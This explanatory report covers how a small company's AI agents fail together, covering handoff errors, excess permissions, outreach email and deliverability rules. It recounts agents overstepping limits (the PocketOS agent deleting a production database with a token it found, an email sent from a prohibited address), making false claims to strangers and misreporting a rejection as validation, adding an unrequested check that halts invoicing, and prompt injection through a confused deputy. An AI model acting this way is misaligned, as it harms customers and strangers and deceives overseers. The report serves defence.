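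Barrak concludes that most final errors begin with the planner. On questions from standardised exams, Gemini's proposals were wrong 7 per cent of the time and GPT-4o's 40 per cent. Barrak also reports "repair rates" of 1 to 10 per cent, which seem to mean that later agents rarely fix a bad proposal.

However, these rates can't be shares of the wrong proposals. GPT-4o was the planner in two of the chains and was wrong in 213 of 526 cases, but only about 84 of the final answers were wrong, so later agents must have corrected at least 129 of the 213, or three in five. The later agents did better when they ran on other models. The chain made up entirely of GPT-4o gave about 60 wrong answers out of 263, while the chain with GPT-4o as planner, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic gave 24. Gemini working alone gave 20.

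This is probably too optimistic for a small company. Barrak's later agents saw the original question and could work out the answer themselves, but the outreach agent sees only the newsletter and has nothing to check it against.

Barrak also compared plain chains, in which each agent passed on the question and a one-letter answer, with chains that had defined roles and a structured handoff. The structured chains were more accurate in 17 of 24 comparisons. The largest gain was on programming questions, where accuracy rose from 61 to 98 per cent, while accuracy on logic questions changed little. They cost two to three times as much as simple single-model setups and took far longer.

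The structured chains differed in several ways at once, so the gain doesn't show that forms alone work this well. Claude on its own scored only 54 per cent on the programming questions, so part of the improvement may have come from giving the model more space to reason. A multiple-choice answer is also much easier to put in a form than a product announcement is.

Agents can also fail to use a correct fact that only one of them holds. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were split between individual agents. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups on the other Claude models between 17 and 36 per cent. In the example company, one such fact is that the reminders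 are still on staging, which only the deployment agent knows.

### What goes wrong in teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the most widely used list of such failures. The list has 14 types of failure and is based on 1,642 records of agent teams at work in seven software frameworks. Human experts developed the list, and a language model then labelled most of the records. The agents ran on models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these results are also well over a year old.

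According to Meiklejohn's (2026) summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, about 44 per cent of the failures, such as agents repeating steps or not recognising when to stop, came from the design of the system. About 32 per cent arose between agents, and the remaining 24 per cent were failures to check the work properly. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together made up less than 3 per cent of all the failures.

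Handoffs may still be risky despite that small share. The 14 types don't include accepting a false statement from another agent, so the reminders mistake would probably count as missing or incorrect verification, which together account for 17 per cent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that the list comes from teams with a common coordinator and workspace. Agents that keep separate private contexts, as rented agents do, can also fail in other ways. For example, one may never discover what another can do.

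The closest study to a repeat with newer models is *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same 14 types to 310 attempts at diagnosing server faults. Each attempt used a single agent, so the study can't confirm the findings about teams. Incorrect verification, in which agents declared success without checking the facts, was the strongest predictor of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which gives figures for the same three models, reports this error in 66 per cent of failed attempts with Gemini-3-Flash and 14 per cent of successful ones.

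### Is a second agent a useful checker?

A second agent is most useful when it has its own evidence. If it reads only the draft newsletter, it can notice a missing date or a sentence that contradicts itself, but it can't tell whether a claim about reminders is true. The table compares using a second agent with other ways to check that announcement.

| Check | What happens to the false announcement | What still gets through |
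|---|---|---|
| Second agent reads the draft | Probably passes | Plausible errors, especially ones that mislead both models |
| Fixed rule on the handoff | Stopped if the status is missing or "staging" | A wrong entry in a valid form |
| Lookup in an outside source of truth, here the release record | Stopped, because the record says "staging" | Mistakes in the record and claims it doesn't cover |
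| Test of the final result, here trying to send a reminder from a live test account | Stopped, because the feature isn't there | Anything the test doesn't try, such as the price |

Studies of model reviewers mostly support this caution. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, particularly ones from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. Cemri and colleagues found that agents assigned to verify work often checked it only superficially. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one forecasting case in which later agents in a chain settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance, and another in which criticism between agents suppressed a correct minority view.

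A model that follows instructions more strictly can be worse at checking another agent's work. Meiklejohn describes an experiment called MAS-FIRE, in which researchers told one agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally. GPT-5 held up in only 6 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent for the older DeepSeek-V3. Meiklejohn attributes the difference to GPT-5's stricter compliance. The founder should therefore be careful with instructions such as "use the product news as given".

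Agent reviewers still have some value. In the same summary, systems with explicit verifiers had fewer failures than those without, and Barrak's later agents corrected many mistakes. A reviewing agent can also look up the release record itself, as a fixed rule would, and it can handle wording that the rule can't, such as a newsletter that clearly implies the feature without naming it.

Some direct evidence supports testing the final result. Cemri and colleagues report a 15.6 per cent improvement from checking the finished work against its overall goal. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the check, because Sebin and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, attribute a gain of the same size to rewritten instructions. They recommend requiring evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alarm, before an agent may count its task as done.

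*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) suggests placing checks in the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for finished work. A company of eight can't build all of these checks for every task. For product claims, the lookup is probably the best place to start, since the release record already exists and a short program can read it. A live test takes more work because an engineer has to write one for each feature, so it makes the most sense for features that customers will pay for.

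### Private data in a handoff

A handoff can also give an agent information it should not have. The outreach agent can read whole customer records, while the marketing agent may read only contact details. Suppose the outreach agent sends the marketing agent a list of practices that might like text reminders, and includes its notes to explain each choice. In one note, it has written that the practice's owner is ill and behind on her payments. The marketing agent's permissions have not changed, but it now has this information in its working text, and perhaps in its memory, and could use it in a personalised email.

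In 2025, Reid and colleagues listed internal privacy breaches among the related risks of multi-agent systems. A form with no field for general comments reduces this risk. Having the outreach agent pass only customer numbers is safer still, because the marketing agent then has to look up each customer with its own credential, which gives it only the contact details. This doesn't help if the list itself reveals something private, such as which practices are behind on their payments.

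## How do agents end up with more access than they need?

Agents accumulate access, a problem called permission creep, because people add permissions to fix failed tasks and see no benefit from removing them later. Least privilege is the rule against this. It means each agent gets only the access its current task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Agents get excess access in five ways.

- A new task brings new access, and nobody removes it afterwards.
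- An agent works under a person's login.
- A key allows more than its label suggests.
- An agent finds a key that someone left in a file.
- An agent with little access gets a better-placed agent to act for it.

Nobody seems to have measured how much more access agents have than they need. The evidence consists of official guidance, vendor advice and a few incidents, reported mostly by the companies involved.

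### New tasks bring new access

Microsoft, which sells access-management software, describes a typical case in its security guidance. A team gives an agent read-only access to a system because its first task needs nothing more. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it a broad role because designing a narrow one takes thought. Microsoft adds that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

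10K, SaaStr's marketing agent, shows how quickly an agent's work can grow. It began in January 2026 as a dashboard, because staff were tired of copying sales figures into a document. The table lists its original task and the tasks SaaStr has added since, with the access that such tasks normally require.

| Task | Access it normally requires |
|---|---|
| Showing sales figures | Reading sales records |
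| Running the newsletter and cleaning the mailing list | Changing contact records and sending bulk email |
| Building advertising campaigns | Using the company's advertising accounts |
| Processing signed contracts and chasing payment | Reading contracts, changing sales records, sending invoices |
| Calculating commissions | Reading each salesperson's deals and commission rates |

10K itself proposed the commission work. SaaStr staff watched 10K handle the invoices for three deals before it handled a fourth alone, and it has sent one incorrect invoice since. Each addition to its work had a reason, so the additions alone don't prove that 10K has too much access.

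One email suggests that SaaStr's agent, 10K, had more access than it needed. Five minutes before going on stage at their own conference, SaaStr's staff asked 10K to invite more than 1,000 founders and investors to a brunch. 10K asked for approval, then sent the invitation from an address that SaaStr had ruled out years earlier. The agent's stored rules prohibited the address, but its credentials evidently still let it send from there, even though no task required it.

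Microsoft points out that permissions that are harmless separately can also be risky in combination. SaaStr had connected Claude to its documents in Google Drive and to the coding platform Replit. Claude read a loose brainstorming document in Drive and put the ideas into a live scoring algorithm without telling anyone, which it couldn't have done with only one of the connections. Staff noticed only because a technical message mentioned the document's name, and they removed both connections that day.

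### Borrowed logins

The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it use an employee's login. The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software weaknesses, includes "Identity and Privilege Abuse" in its list for agentic applications. According to a summary by Aikido, a security vendor, agents often inherit a user's identity, along with powerful credentials and open sessions that they may reuse or pass to other agents.

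In the example company, the deployment agent might run under the login of the engineer who maintains it. It could then access everything she can, including passwords for systems it never works on. The company may also hesitate to close her account when she leaves, because closing it would stop releases.

The marketing agent has a similar problem because it uses a shared database account, which has to allow whatever any of its five users needs. Support staff open whole customer records, so the marketing agent can open them too. Giving the agent customer numbers instead of private notes won't protect those notes until it has its own account.

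Some agents have too much access from the start. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national cyber agencies from five countries, gives as examples a calendar agent that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

### PocketOS: a key for domains that could delete a database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it lost its production database because a key allowed more than its label suggested and was stored in a file where an agent could find it. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

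The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, it came across a credential that didn't match. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It looked for an access token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting storage. The agent sent a single request without asking anyone, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation. Nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups that PocketOS could see.

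When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but the model composed it after the deletion, and it may not describe what led to it. The request and the token's permissions are better evidence.

### What PocketOS got back, and when

Early reports of the incident disagree with later ones, partly because Crane published his account before the recovery.

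| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | The agent deletes the database in the afternoon. Crane contacts Railway within ten minutes. |
| Saturday 25 April | Drivers arrive to collect cars, and the rental firms have no record of them. Crane helps the firms rebuild bookings from payments, calendars and emails. PocketOS restores a backup that is three months old. |
| Sunday 26 April | Railway's chief executive gets in touch with Crane, and Railway restores the data within 30 minutes. |
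| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes its own account. |

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date of the deletion, and an ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), gives the date of the recovery. The 30 minutes began with the chief executive's contact with Crane, so PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows Crane's message about the recovery dated 27 April, probably because of a difference in time zones.

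International Business Times UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) reports that systems were offline for more than 30 hours, but Crane's post doesn't support this. He had waited 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again, but from the old backup and with large gaps.

Those gaps were temporary. Railway says in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. Crane has confirmed that Railway recovered the data, though no outside party seems to have checked whether anything was missing.

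The two companies' statements about backups are compatible. Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway also kept copies elsewhere for disasters, but Crane didn't know he could count on them. Railway says the deletion made the backups look unavailable on his screen.

### Who was at fault?

Crane says the protection Cursor advertised against destructive actions failed to stop Cursor's own agent. He also blames Railway for deleting a live volume without confirmation, storing backups on the volume they were meant to protect, and issuing tokens without limits. He writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

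Railway accepts part of this criticism. Abdelwahab, who works there, concedes that deletions made through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while those made through the older route the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route. Its chief executive put more emphasis on the customer's role, telling ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had a token with full permissions.

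Crane and Abdelwahab disagree most directly about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab says PocketOS's token had the broadest of several scopes, and that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, such as staging. He admits the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

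Both seem partly right. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens limit where a key works but not what it can do there. So a token created to manage production's domains might still have been able to delete production's data. Railway did offer permissions for particular actions, but through a system designed for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

PocketOS was also at fault, because it left a working token in a file its agent could read and its only other usable backup was three months old. A small company can't change how its hosting company's tokens work, but it can keep them away from its agents and test what each new token allows before storing it.

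### The confused deputy

An agent can also cause harm with access it is supposed to have. Someone without that access can get the agent to use it on their behalf, in which case the agent is called a confused deputy. That person doesn't have to steal a password, because the agent uses its own.

In the example company, the outreach agent reads replies from strangers and is allowed to file tasks for the deployment agent. This is useful when a prospect reports that the sign-up page is broken. But a stranger could also send a request for a harmful change that looks like a fault report. If the outreach agent passes it on, the deployment agent receives it as an internal task and carries it out with valid credentials, so the stranger can change production without having access to it.

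A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same input. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent can therefore follow instructions contained in an email or web page, a problem known as prompt injection. Filters catch some of these instructions, but the agencies say such controls are only a partial remedy.

An insider can also exploit an agent's excess access. In a hypothetical scenario from the agencies, a company lets an agent install security updates and gives it broad permission to change files. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the update and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow the deletion and nothing checks whether the employee has the right to request it.

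### How to work out an agent's effective reach

The access table for the example company lists what each agent can do directly. To find an agent's effective reach, the founder also has to draw a link from each agent to every other agent that reads something it can write. An agent's effective reach is its own access plus the access of every agent she can get to from it by following the links.

If *D*(*x*) is the direct access of *x*, the reach of *a* is the union of *D*(*x*) over *a* itself and every *x* connected to *a* by a chain of links. A stranger counts as a starting point with no direct access.

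Text reaches the company's agents through four links. Strangers write to the outreach agent, which files tasks for the deployment agent. The deployment agent writes the product news that the marketing agent reads. The marketing agent writes the newsletter and the customer labels that the outreach agent reads.

| Starting point | Direct access | Reach with all four links | Reach if the outreach agent can't file tasks |
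|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | None | Everything that the three agents can do | What the outreach agent can do |
| Outreach agent | Customer records, individual emails | Everything that the three agents can do | Only its own access |
| Marketing agent | Mailing lists, newsletters, website pages, uploads | Everything that the three agents can do | Its own access and the outreach agent's |
| Deployment agent | All code, the whole database, servers, backups, domain settings | Everything that the three agents can do | Everything that the three agents can do |

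The four links connect the agents in a ring, so in the worst case the differences between their permissions give no protection. Removing one link stops strangers from reaching production, but they could still try to get customer records out of the outreach agent, which reads those records and sends email.

Shared data can reconnect agents that had been separated, without anyone noticing. The outreach agent writes notes on customer records, and the deployment agent can read the whole database. If the deployment agent reads those notes while updating the database, a stranger's words may reach it even though the outreach agent never sent it a task. To prevent this, the founder would have to keep the notes out of what the deployment agent's tools return.

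An agent that can read a file containing a key also has access to everything that key unlocks. The PocketOS agent was assigned to work on staging, but it could reach production as soon as someone saved the token where the agent could read it.

This method shows the worst outcome but not how likely it is. It treats a newsletter that might mislead the outreach agent the same as a task the deployment agent is meant to carry out. It takes perhaps an hour for three agents, but would take far longer for twenty because every pair can have a link in each direction.

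### Rules in a prompt and rules in software

Many companies try to limit an agent by forbidding actions in its prompt, the text that instructs the model. This makes a forbidden action less likely, while a rule in software blocks it regardless of the model's input or output. Crane calls prompts "advisory, not enforcing" and argues that the limits belong in the services that agents connect to.

An agent that nearly always follows a rule may still break it if the rule applies often. If the agent obeys the rule 99.9 per cent of the time, and each occasion is independent, the chance of at least one breach over 1,000 occasions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

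Written rules also have gaps. The rule that the PocketOS agent later said it had broken prohibited destructive commands in git, the software that tracks changes to code. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. A person would probably see that the rule's purpose covers both, and the agent wrote as much afterwards, but it hadn't acted on that reading.

SaaStr could turn its instruction about the prohibited address into a technical restriction by removing that address from the ones 10K's email account may use. The email service would then reject the message, whereas repeating the instruction more firmly would leave the agent able to break it. SaaStr drew much the same conclusion, that irreversible actions need a stop that doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

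A software rule covers only the route where someone installed it. Railway's 48-hour delay applied to deletions made through the dashboard, but the agent used another route. The safest place for the rule is the service that holds the data, because every route ends there.

Software rules are also rigid. At SaaStr, an agent added a check to contract processing that nobody had requested. The check skipped a signed deal because the contract had an unexpected title, and invoicing stopped working unnoticed for a while. This is one reason to let only people change such rules. The cyber agencies likewise advise companies not to let agents change their own permissions.

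Prompts are still useful for rules that need judgement. Software can prevent the outreach agent from emailing a suppressed address, but it can't easily detect that a customer has just had a death in the family. A company should put a rule in software when it can state the rule exactly and a breach would do serious harm.

### What each remedy would have done at PocketOS

Official guidance largely agrees on the remedies for excess access. Aikido's summary of OWASP's list recommends isolated identities, short-lived credentials, permissions limited to particular tasks, and a check on every action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend the same measures and many more, some of which a company without a security team couldn't carry out. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the example company's deployment agent.

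| Remedy | Effect on the deletion at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Separate identity for the agent | None by itself, because the agent used a token that it found |
| Token limited to changing domains | Railway's system would have rejected the request |
| Token that expires after the domain work | The request would have failed if the token had expired by 24 April |
| Authority limited to the staging task | The request would have failed, because it concerned production |
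| Fresh check on each deletion | The request would have failed only if the check covered more than the token's validity |
| Monthly review | Uncertain; it depends on the token's age and on whether anyone searched the files for keys |

A separate identity means each agent has its own account and keys. Microsoft recommends that each also have a named owner and a written purpose. In the example company, a separate account for the marketing agent would mean paying for another user on the customer database. But that account could exclude private notes, and the founder could shut it off without locking out the marketer and the support staff. She could also trace a change to the agent, rather than only to an account shared by five users.

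Narrow, expiring credentials limit what a key can do and how long it works. Microsoft suggests giving an agent little access by default and more only while it does a particular job. The deployment agent could normally read code and change staging, then receive a production key for 30 minutes when an engineer approves a release. If that key were left in a file, it would be useless the next day. The company has to set up a system to issue these keys, and a slow release may fail halfway through when its key expires.

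An agent can still do damage with a key before it expires. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a 30-minute key would leave enough time for a similar one. Abdelwahab says an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's newer connection for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Those limits prevent actions outside the set, but an agent can still misuse the tools it has.

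It is also hard to know in advance how narrow a key should be. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask, but do not answer, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, summarises them on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and still invites comments.

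Until a better method exists, the company can start an agent with very little access and add more when a task fails. The cyber agencies recommend this kind of gradual approach, but it leads back to permission creep unless every addition has an end date.

### Limiting what one agent can ask of another

The most direct remedy for the confused deputy problem is to restrict permissions whenever one agent gives another a task. The second agent works with only the permissions that both agents have, so the first cannot gain extra access by delegating.

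Suppose the outreach agent asks the deployment agent to correct a sales status on 200 customer records. Both agents are allowed to change that field, so the task goes ahead. If the outreach agent asks for a change to the live code, the task fails because the outreach agent has no access to code. It also fails if the outreach agent is passing on a stranger's request.

The rule, if applied strictly, also blocks the honest report of a broken sign-up page. The company could give the outreach agent one narrow permission, to request a proposed fix on staging. An engineer would then decide whether the fix goes to production. This keeps the useful part of the arrangement, but every report takes some of the engineer's time. She has to read the proposed change because the stranger's text may have shaped it.

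Few small companies could build this in full. The deployment agent would need to track where each task came from, and every tool would have to check that origin as well as the agent. Booth and colleagues list acting on someone else's behalf among their open questions. For now, the example company could approximate it by running two versions of the deployment agent. Tasks from other agents would go to a version with access only to staging, and tasks from engineers would go to one with access to production.

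### Fresh checks and a monthly review

A service can check an agent's permissions when it starts work, or again at each privileged action, such as deleting data or changing someone's access. Permission given at the start can be out of date an hour later. In another of the cyber agencies' invented scenarios, an attacker takes over one component of a customer-support agent. The agent keeps relying on old approvals, and the attacker gets into customer accounts. Microsoft advises that each service repeat the check itself and not assume that the software passing it the request has done so.

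Railway's system did check the PocketOS request, and the token was valid. A useful check would have verified that this agent was allowed to delete this volume as part of this task. Such checks slow the agent slightly, and if they all depend on one central service, its failure stops every agent. For rented software, the company depends on whatever checks the vendor has built.

A monthly review catches what the other remedies miss. One engineer lists every key and account that the agents can use, what each one allows and when an agent last used it. The engineer then revokes any access the agents don't need for their current tasks, searches their files for stray keys and redraws the links between agents. Microsoft recommends regular reviews, with a new approval whenever an agent's work changes substantially. The OECD survey suggests that few small firms regularly review even their human staff's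 access.

If access becomes unnecessary at a random point in the month, a monthly review leaves it in place for about 15 days on average. More frequent reviews shorten this delay but take more of the engineer's time. She will also sometimes revoke a key that an agent needs only once a quarter, and the agent's next attempt to use it will fail. This is inconvenient but easy to fix, provided whoever restores the key gives it an expiry date.

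## What goes wrong when agents contact customers and strangers?

An agent with narrow access can still do harm if it can write to people outside the company. An engineer can often restore a deleted record, but the company can't recall an email from a stranger's inbox and can only send a correction. A message may also promise a price or feature that the recipient then expects to get. Because the marketing and outreach agents share an email domain with the staff, spam reports about one agent's messages can keep everyone's mail out of inboxes.

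Nobody seems to have measured how often companies' agents send harmful messages. The most detailed accounts come from SaaStr, which describes its own failures, and from AI Village, which publishes what its agents do.

### Offers, dates and prices

In late 2025 SaaStr had four agent incidents in one week, two of them in messages to customers. In one, a vendor's outreach agent started an A/B test, sending people different versions of a message to see which worked better, and one version offered free tickets to the 2026 conference. Nobody at SaaStr had approved the test or the offer. The vendor didn't notice the problem, and although SaaStr's staff caught it fairly quickly, the company still lost over $2,000.

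In the other incident, an agent invited people to a London event that had already taken place. A language model has no clock, so it has today's date only if software supplies it. A short program could have checked the event's date and stopped the email. SaaStr says both agents now have better limits, but qualifies each claim with "we think."

A company can restrict offers in a similar way. SaaStr lets Amelia AI, the agent that answers website visitors, apply discounts on a schedule and within set limits. SaaStr considers this more consistent than its salespeople, who might offer as much as 34 per cent off when they seemed to be losing a deal. In the example company, the marketing agent could choose from three discount codes. The billing system would reject any other code, but the agent could still write "your first year is free" in an email.

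Getting an agent's tone right takes longer. SaaStr tuned one outreach agent every day for 30 days and went through 47 versions before the agent stopped being too aggressive on pricing. Staff also had to review its first 1,000 emails. At one minute each, that is about 17 hours of reading, which would be a heavy load for the example company's founder.

Advertisements and web pages are easier to correct than emails. The marketer can stop a campaign or fix a price within minutes of noticing the mistake. But she can't recover the money already spent on clicks, and some customers may have bought at the wrong price. This may be why SaaStr still has a person publish the advertisements that its marketing agent, 10K, prepares.

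### An approval that missed the wrong address

10K had asked for approval, but it still sent the brunch invitation from a prohibited address. According to SaaStr (2026), staff first gave the job to another agent, Annie, which replied that it could find only 17 suitable guests, although it had access to all the data. 10K then searched 10,000 records and removed a software company that it had confused with an investment firm. It also sent a sample and worked out how to use a bulk-email service it had not used before.

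The agent also broke a second stored rule, which required it to pass irreversible actions to another model for review. The account implies that someone then approved the email from the back of a moving car and either overlooked the address or didn't see it. SaaStr blames its own haste as much as the agent. It doesn't report any complaints from the 1,000 or so recipients, so the harm may have been small.

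### AI Village's emails to strangers

The brunch guests had registered for the conference, but in autumn 2025 the agents in AI Village wrote to people who had never heard of them. Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. According to AI Village, most of the emails contained false statements, but the agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone. AI Village's post originally described the 300 emails as sent. Willison (2025) quotes that wording in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, so the higher figure still circulates.

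The charity emails promoted a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives wrote to two different agents, and both declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool. After dozens more emails, Claude Opus 4.1 was telling other charities that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, even though it had recorded the rejection in its own notes.

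The game emails show that agents can also start making false claims without a misleading handoff. Most of the Claude agents were accurate at first but began inventing things after five to ten messages. One made up teacher testimonials and player counts. Someone who checked only a campaign's first five emails would probably have approved it. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed truthful, but it sent only seven emails, too few to show that it would have stayed truthful over dozens.

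At Christmas the operators gave the agents a new goal of doing random acts of kindness. According to Willison's reconstruction from the project's public records, Claude Opus 4.5 found an email address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in the raw record of a code change. It thanked Pike and two other well-known programmers by email within half an hour. The unrequested email to Pike was labelled as coming from an AI system, and nobody seems to have disputed its account of his career, but he was still furious and said so publicly.

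It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes an AI Village summary that mentions "hundreds of unsolicited emails" and complaints from two more programmers. That total is hard to confirm. Opus 4.5's sent folder held 59 messages after the one to Pike, but other agents were also sending emails.

The operators then told the agents not to send unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, conceded that they should probably have done this when the agents began writing to charities, and said the agents were complying so far. Willison objects that a person should decide whether to contact a stranger. He first thought the operators should have disabled the email accounts instead, but then realised that agents with free use of a web browser could open new ones.

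### How mailbox providers judge a sender

Google, Yahoo and Microsoft decide whether a message reaches their users' inboxes, goes to the spam folder or bounces. They begin by checking where it came from, using three standards:

- **SPF** lists the servers that may send mail for a domain.
- **DKIM** adds a signature that shows which domain sent the message and whether anyone has altered it.
- **DMARC** links those two checks to the sender address that the recipient sees, and tells the provider what to do with messages that fail.

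An unwanted email can pass all three, so providers also track a sender's reputation, which depends heavily on how many recipients report its mail as spam. The thresholds in the table come from Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* and Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*.

| Provider | Spam reports | Threshold for bulk senders | Consequences |
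|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Below 0.1 per cent, and never 0.3 per cent or more, calculated daily | About 5,000 messages in 24 hours to personal Gmail accounts | Fewer messages reach inboxes; above 0.3 per cent, bulk senders can't get Google's help with delivery problems |
| Yahoo | Below 0.3 per cent of mail delivered to the inbox | No published number | Yahoo may delay the sender's mail |
| Microsoft | No published figure | More than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts | Mail that fails the three standards goes to junk, and Microsoft may later reject it |

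Palisade's *Yahoo bulk sender requirements*, a vendor's guide, confirmed in July 2026 that Yahoo still used the 0.3 per cent limit. The limit is stricter than it looks because Yahoo divides complaints by the number of messages that reach the inbox, not the number sent. If the company sends 1,000 messages, 600 reach the inbox and two people report them, the company might calculate a rate of 0.2 per cent, but Yahoo would calculate 0.33 per cent, which is over the limit.

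Google adds up all mail from the same primary domain, including its subdomains. If the marketing agent sends 2,500 messages from the main address and the outreach agent sends 2,500 from a subdomain, Google permanently classifies the company as a bulk sender. Microsoft counts messages by the domain in the visible sender address, according to *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*.

Separate subdomains can still help at Yahoo, which keeps a reputation for each signing domain and each server address. Yahoo advises companies not to send marketing from the same servers as alerts and other individual mail. Separating the two would help protect the appointment confirmations that the example company's product emails to pet owners.

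Google's rules for senders cover email to personal Gmail accounts but not to the business accounts it hosts, so they apply when an agent writes to a vet's free Gmail address but not to a practice with its own domain on Google's service. Google's *Email sender guidelines* advise against writing to people who haven't signed up, which outreach agents often do, and warn that suddenly doubling the volume of mail can damage a sender's reputation. An agent can easily cause such a jump. SaaStr reports that one outreach agent sends 3,221 emails a month, compared with 75 to 285 for a human salesperson.

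### How two agents can exceed the limit together

Suppose the founder allows each agent two spam reports a day. On Tuesday the marketing agent sends the newsletter and the outreach agent writes to 100 prospects. On Wednesday only the outreach agent sends anything. All the messages go to personal Gmail accounts and reach the inbox.

| Day and sender | Messages | Spam reports | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
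| Tuesday, marketing agent | 2,400 | 2 | 0.08 per cent |
| Tuesday, outreach agent | 100 | 2 | 2 per cent |
| Tuesday, whole domain | 2,500 | 4 | 0.16 per cent |
| Wednesday, whole domain | 100 | 1 | 1 per cent |

Each agent stays within its own limit, but the domain's spam rate exceeds Google's 0.1 per cent threshold on Tuesday and is far above 0.3 per cent on Wednesday. One bad day at this volume probably does little harm, since a domain's reputation builds up over time. But if this happens every Wednesday, delivery of the newsletter will suffer too.

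Counting reports separately for each agent causes the problem. The domain's rate is the average of the two agents' rates, weighted by volume, so it stays below 0.1 per cent if both of theirs do. But a single report puts an agent that sends 100 messages above 0.1 per cent. The company should set one limit for the whole domain and set both agents' tools to stop sending when their combined reports reach it. On Tuesday that limit would be two reports.

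Two agents can also provoke reports that neither would alone, because a vet who hears from both on the same day is presumably more likely to report the second message.

### Duplicate contact and suppression lists

A suppression list, which names the people a company must not contact, works only if every agent uses the same one. SaaStr found five separate copies of one of its suppression rules. When staff asked an agent to enforce a rule, it typically changed only the copy they had pointed to. SaaStr now advises asking where else a rule exists before changing it. SaaStr doesn't say whether anyone got an unwanted email because of the five copies.

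Standard unsubscribe links can create the same gap. Google requires bulk senders to offer one-click unsubscribe for marketing mail, but the click only has to remove the person from the mailing list used for that message. A vet who unsubscribes from the newsletter may still be on the outreach agent's list of prospects. The vet would reasonably expect all marketing to stop, so the example company should apply the request to both agents.

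A do-not-contact list of individual addresses isn't enough when a company sells to businesses. If one partner in a practice asks for no more email, an outreach agent may write to the other partner instead. The two Heifer representatives who answered separately show how easily several agents can approach one organisation. The company can stop emailing everyone at the practice when someone asks on the practice's behalf, and can check for recent contact by organisation as well as by address.

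### What the law requires

In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act covers commercial email to businesses as well as consumers. Each email that breaks the law can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, according to the FTC, which enforces the Act. According to *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026*, a message needs accurate sender details, an honest subject line, a postal address and a way to opt out, and must be identified as an advertisement. The sender has ten business days to honour an opt-out. Google and Yahoo expect senders to do so within two days, so a company that meets only the legal deadline may still damage its reputation.

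In Britain, whether a marketing email needs prior consent depends on who receives it. A company may email another company without prior consent, according to *Electronic mail marketing*, guidance from the data protection regulator, the ICO. But the ICO treats sole traders and some partnerships as individuals. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), marketing email to individuals generally requires consent, with an exception known as the soft opt-in for some people who have given the sender their contact details.

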